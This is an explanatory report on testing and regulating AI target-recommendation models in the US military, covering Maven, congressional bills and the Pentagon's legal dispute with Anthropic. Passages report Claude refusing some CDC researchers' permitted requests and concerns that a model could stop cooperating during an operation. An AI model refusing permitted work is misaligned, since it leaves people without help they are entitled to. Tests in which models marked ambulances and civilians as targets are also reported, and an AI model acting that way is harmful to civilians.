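A human comparison group should consist of working analysts with the same files, time limit and access to further information as the model. Analysts should also be tested while reviewing the model's proposals, as they would at work, because separate tests cannot show how often the two together would make errors. If analysts alone wrongly accept 6% of civilian buildings as targets and the model alone accepts 4%, requiring both to agree would let through 0.24% if their errors were independent, and 4% if the analysts always deferred to the model. A real team's rate would fall between those figures.

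Testers also need sites whose true use they know. Schools and warehouses beside the military's own bases would be convenient, but test results from buildings in Virginia may not apply to buildings in Iran.

The Pentagon already does some testing of this kind. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. The government did not dispute this account in the lawsuit, which Anthropic brought against the Pentagon. But the results are not public, and the ruling does not mention whether the tasks include identifying targets.

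Evaluators may have little time to test new models. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release and creates a board that can waive testing rules not set by statute. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum neither named an office to provide assurance nor directed money to it. They support faster adoption and argue that rushed evaluation will hinder it, since operators bypass systems they don't trust. Special operators in Somalia bypassed an early version of Maven for this reason.

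### The cost of delay

Delaying a model's use until it has been tested can also lead to deaths. Analysts may fail to find a missile launcher before it kills soldiers or civilians, and a model that could have spotted a family near a target cannot help while it is still being evaluated. Commanders who observe and decide faster than their enemy also have an advantage. Gary Corn, the former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that the question is how fast a country chooses to, "or can afford not to", run with scissors.

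A rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a new model would save a lives a day, while flaws that a test would find and fix would cost e lives a day. The test takes T of the N days before the next model replaces this one. Testing first saves more lives if

e / a > T / N

A 30-day test of a model that would be in service for 300 days is justified only if the model's flaws would otherwise kill more than a tenth as many people as the model saves. If models were replaced every 90 days, the threshold would rise to a third. Rapid replacement is therefore a reason to avoid long tests or to replace models less often. Nobody has published good estimates of a or e.

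A military can keep using its previous, tested model while it waits to release a new one. It then forgoes only the new model's improvement over the old one, which is usually a much smaller loss than having no model at all. It could also release the new model first for tasks such as searching for signs of civilians, where a false alarm takes up minutes.

Delaying a strike by an hour to check the target may give a launcher's crew time to fire, but the same delay usually carries much less risk when the target is a building that has stood for decades.

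### Directive 3000.09 and its scope

The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers the development, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive requires human judgment, but a person does not have to approve each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A commander can assess the area, decide to deploy a weapon and let it operate by itself.

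Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. The definition does not address how the person chose them. If an officer picks a building because a language model wrote a misleading summary, a missile sent there still meets the definition. Software that only recommends targets is not obviously a weapon system, so the directive seems poorly suited to addressing most of the errors a model in Maven could make.

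Lyngaas reports that the law sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the process leading to a strike. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or their reliability. But the Institute for Law & AI lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. Both statements can be correct if the Service meant that no law yet sets a standard of reliability.

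### Staff for testing and civilian protection

Testing rules need people to carry them out, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office checks whether systems work under realistic conditions.

The Pentagon's civilian-protection work has also shrunk. The Pentagon adopted a civilian-harm plan in 2022, and federal law requires it to run a centre for analysis and training on the subject. Oliverio reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the programme had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for its data platform had ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Losing the platform makes false positives harder to study, because without a consistent record of who died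 and why, the military can't easily work out whether strikes that relied on AI go wrong more often than others.

### Bills before Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the most detailed proposal on 10 June, as part of the annual defence bill. It would require that people can supervise and stop the systems it covers, and that those systems record the data and logic behind target selection. Such records might have shown which part of Maven recommended the Minab school. The proposal would also create a repository for failures and near-misses, and a count of near-misses would give some idea of how many errors reviewers catch.

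The committee's text largely follows a Democratic bill published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026), which covers more than weapons. The bill would require the Pentagon to sort its AI capabilities, with some exemptions, by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to civilians and its own personnel. That is more specific than asking for "appropriate" judgment everywhere, though the Pentagon would still decide which level was appropriate.

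The House version deals more directly with decision-support systems. It would require new or revised guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A list of provisions from the House Armed Services Committee also includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The published descriptions of the two versions don't mention a maximum false-positive rate.

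The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not taken up its own since a procedural vote failed that month, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that negotiators were still working on a compromise in early December. If Congress doesn't pass a final version before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bills expire and Democratic-led committees will start again.

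### International proposals

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, a response by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to the 2023 directive, says the United States, China, Russia, Israel, the United Kingdom and several other countries had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding treaty. The countries it lists were also investing heavily in military AI.

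A treaty limited to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves would not cover a system like Maven, in which people approve the targets. A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 is broader and calls for testing within well-defined uses, but it is not binding.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms let military customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

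Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare was much narrower than some coverage implied. It did not bar Claude from Maven, and Anthropic told the Pentagon that it had no objection to an operational use that one of its executives had reportedly questioned. Even if Anthropic had won the argument completely, the military could still have used Claude to sort intelligence and propose targets for people to approve.

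#### Two kinds of unreliability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He said the company based its limits on what it knew about how its models fail and was not trying to second-guess military expertise. The later tests in which Claude models drew boxes around ambulances and civilians are consistent with his concern.

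The Pentagon warned that people could die if Claude stopped cooperating during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In a somewhat similar earlier case, Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

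Both sides could be right about the same model, since it might mark a school as a target when it should abstain and also refuse to analyse a launcher when soldiers need an answer. Other suppliers' models showed the same faults in the Vals AI study. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

A Pentagon memo had also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later backed away from that claim, after the company gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access or change a model once the military has deployed it.

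#### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon holds that officials who answer to the president and voters should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier's power to withhold or restrict important technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no harm. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the military would need to call the company in real time for exceptions to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, that requirement would be a serious problem in combat.

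Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but declined to supply Claude for uses the company considered unsafe. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The limits were only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them or see how the military used Claude.

The "all lawful uses" standard does little to settle questions of reliability, because the law sets few requirements for how well a model must work. The Pentagon judges that through its own testing. A supplier's contract is a weak substitute for public rules because it binds only that supplier's customers and the company can renegotiate it in private. A legal standard for accuracy would address much of Anthropic's concern without giving a company a say over operations.

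#### The legal position

The government used two statutes against Anthropic, and the courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the actions unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process. The court also found that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

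On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. The majority held that the law, which refers to "any person", does not require malicious intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. The dissenting judge would have required malice.

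Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, during the hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". These descriptions would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Such petitions usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, also considers this one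 more promising than most because of the dissent and the conflicting California ruling. For now, the first designation is permanently blocked, but the second still lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.
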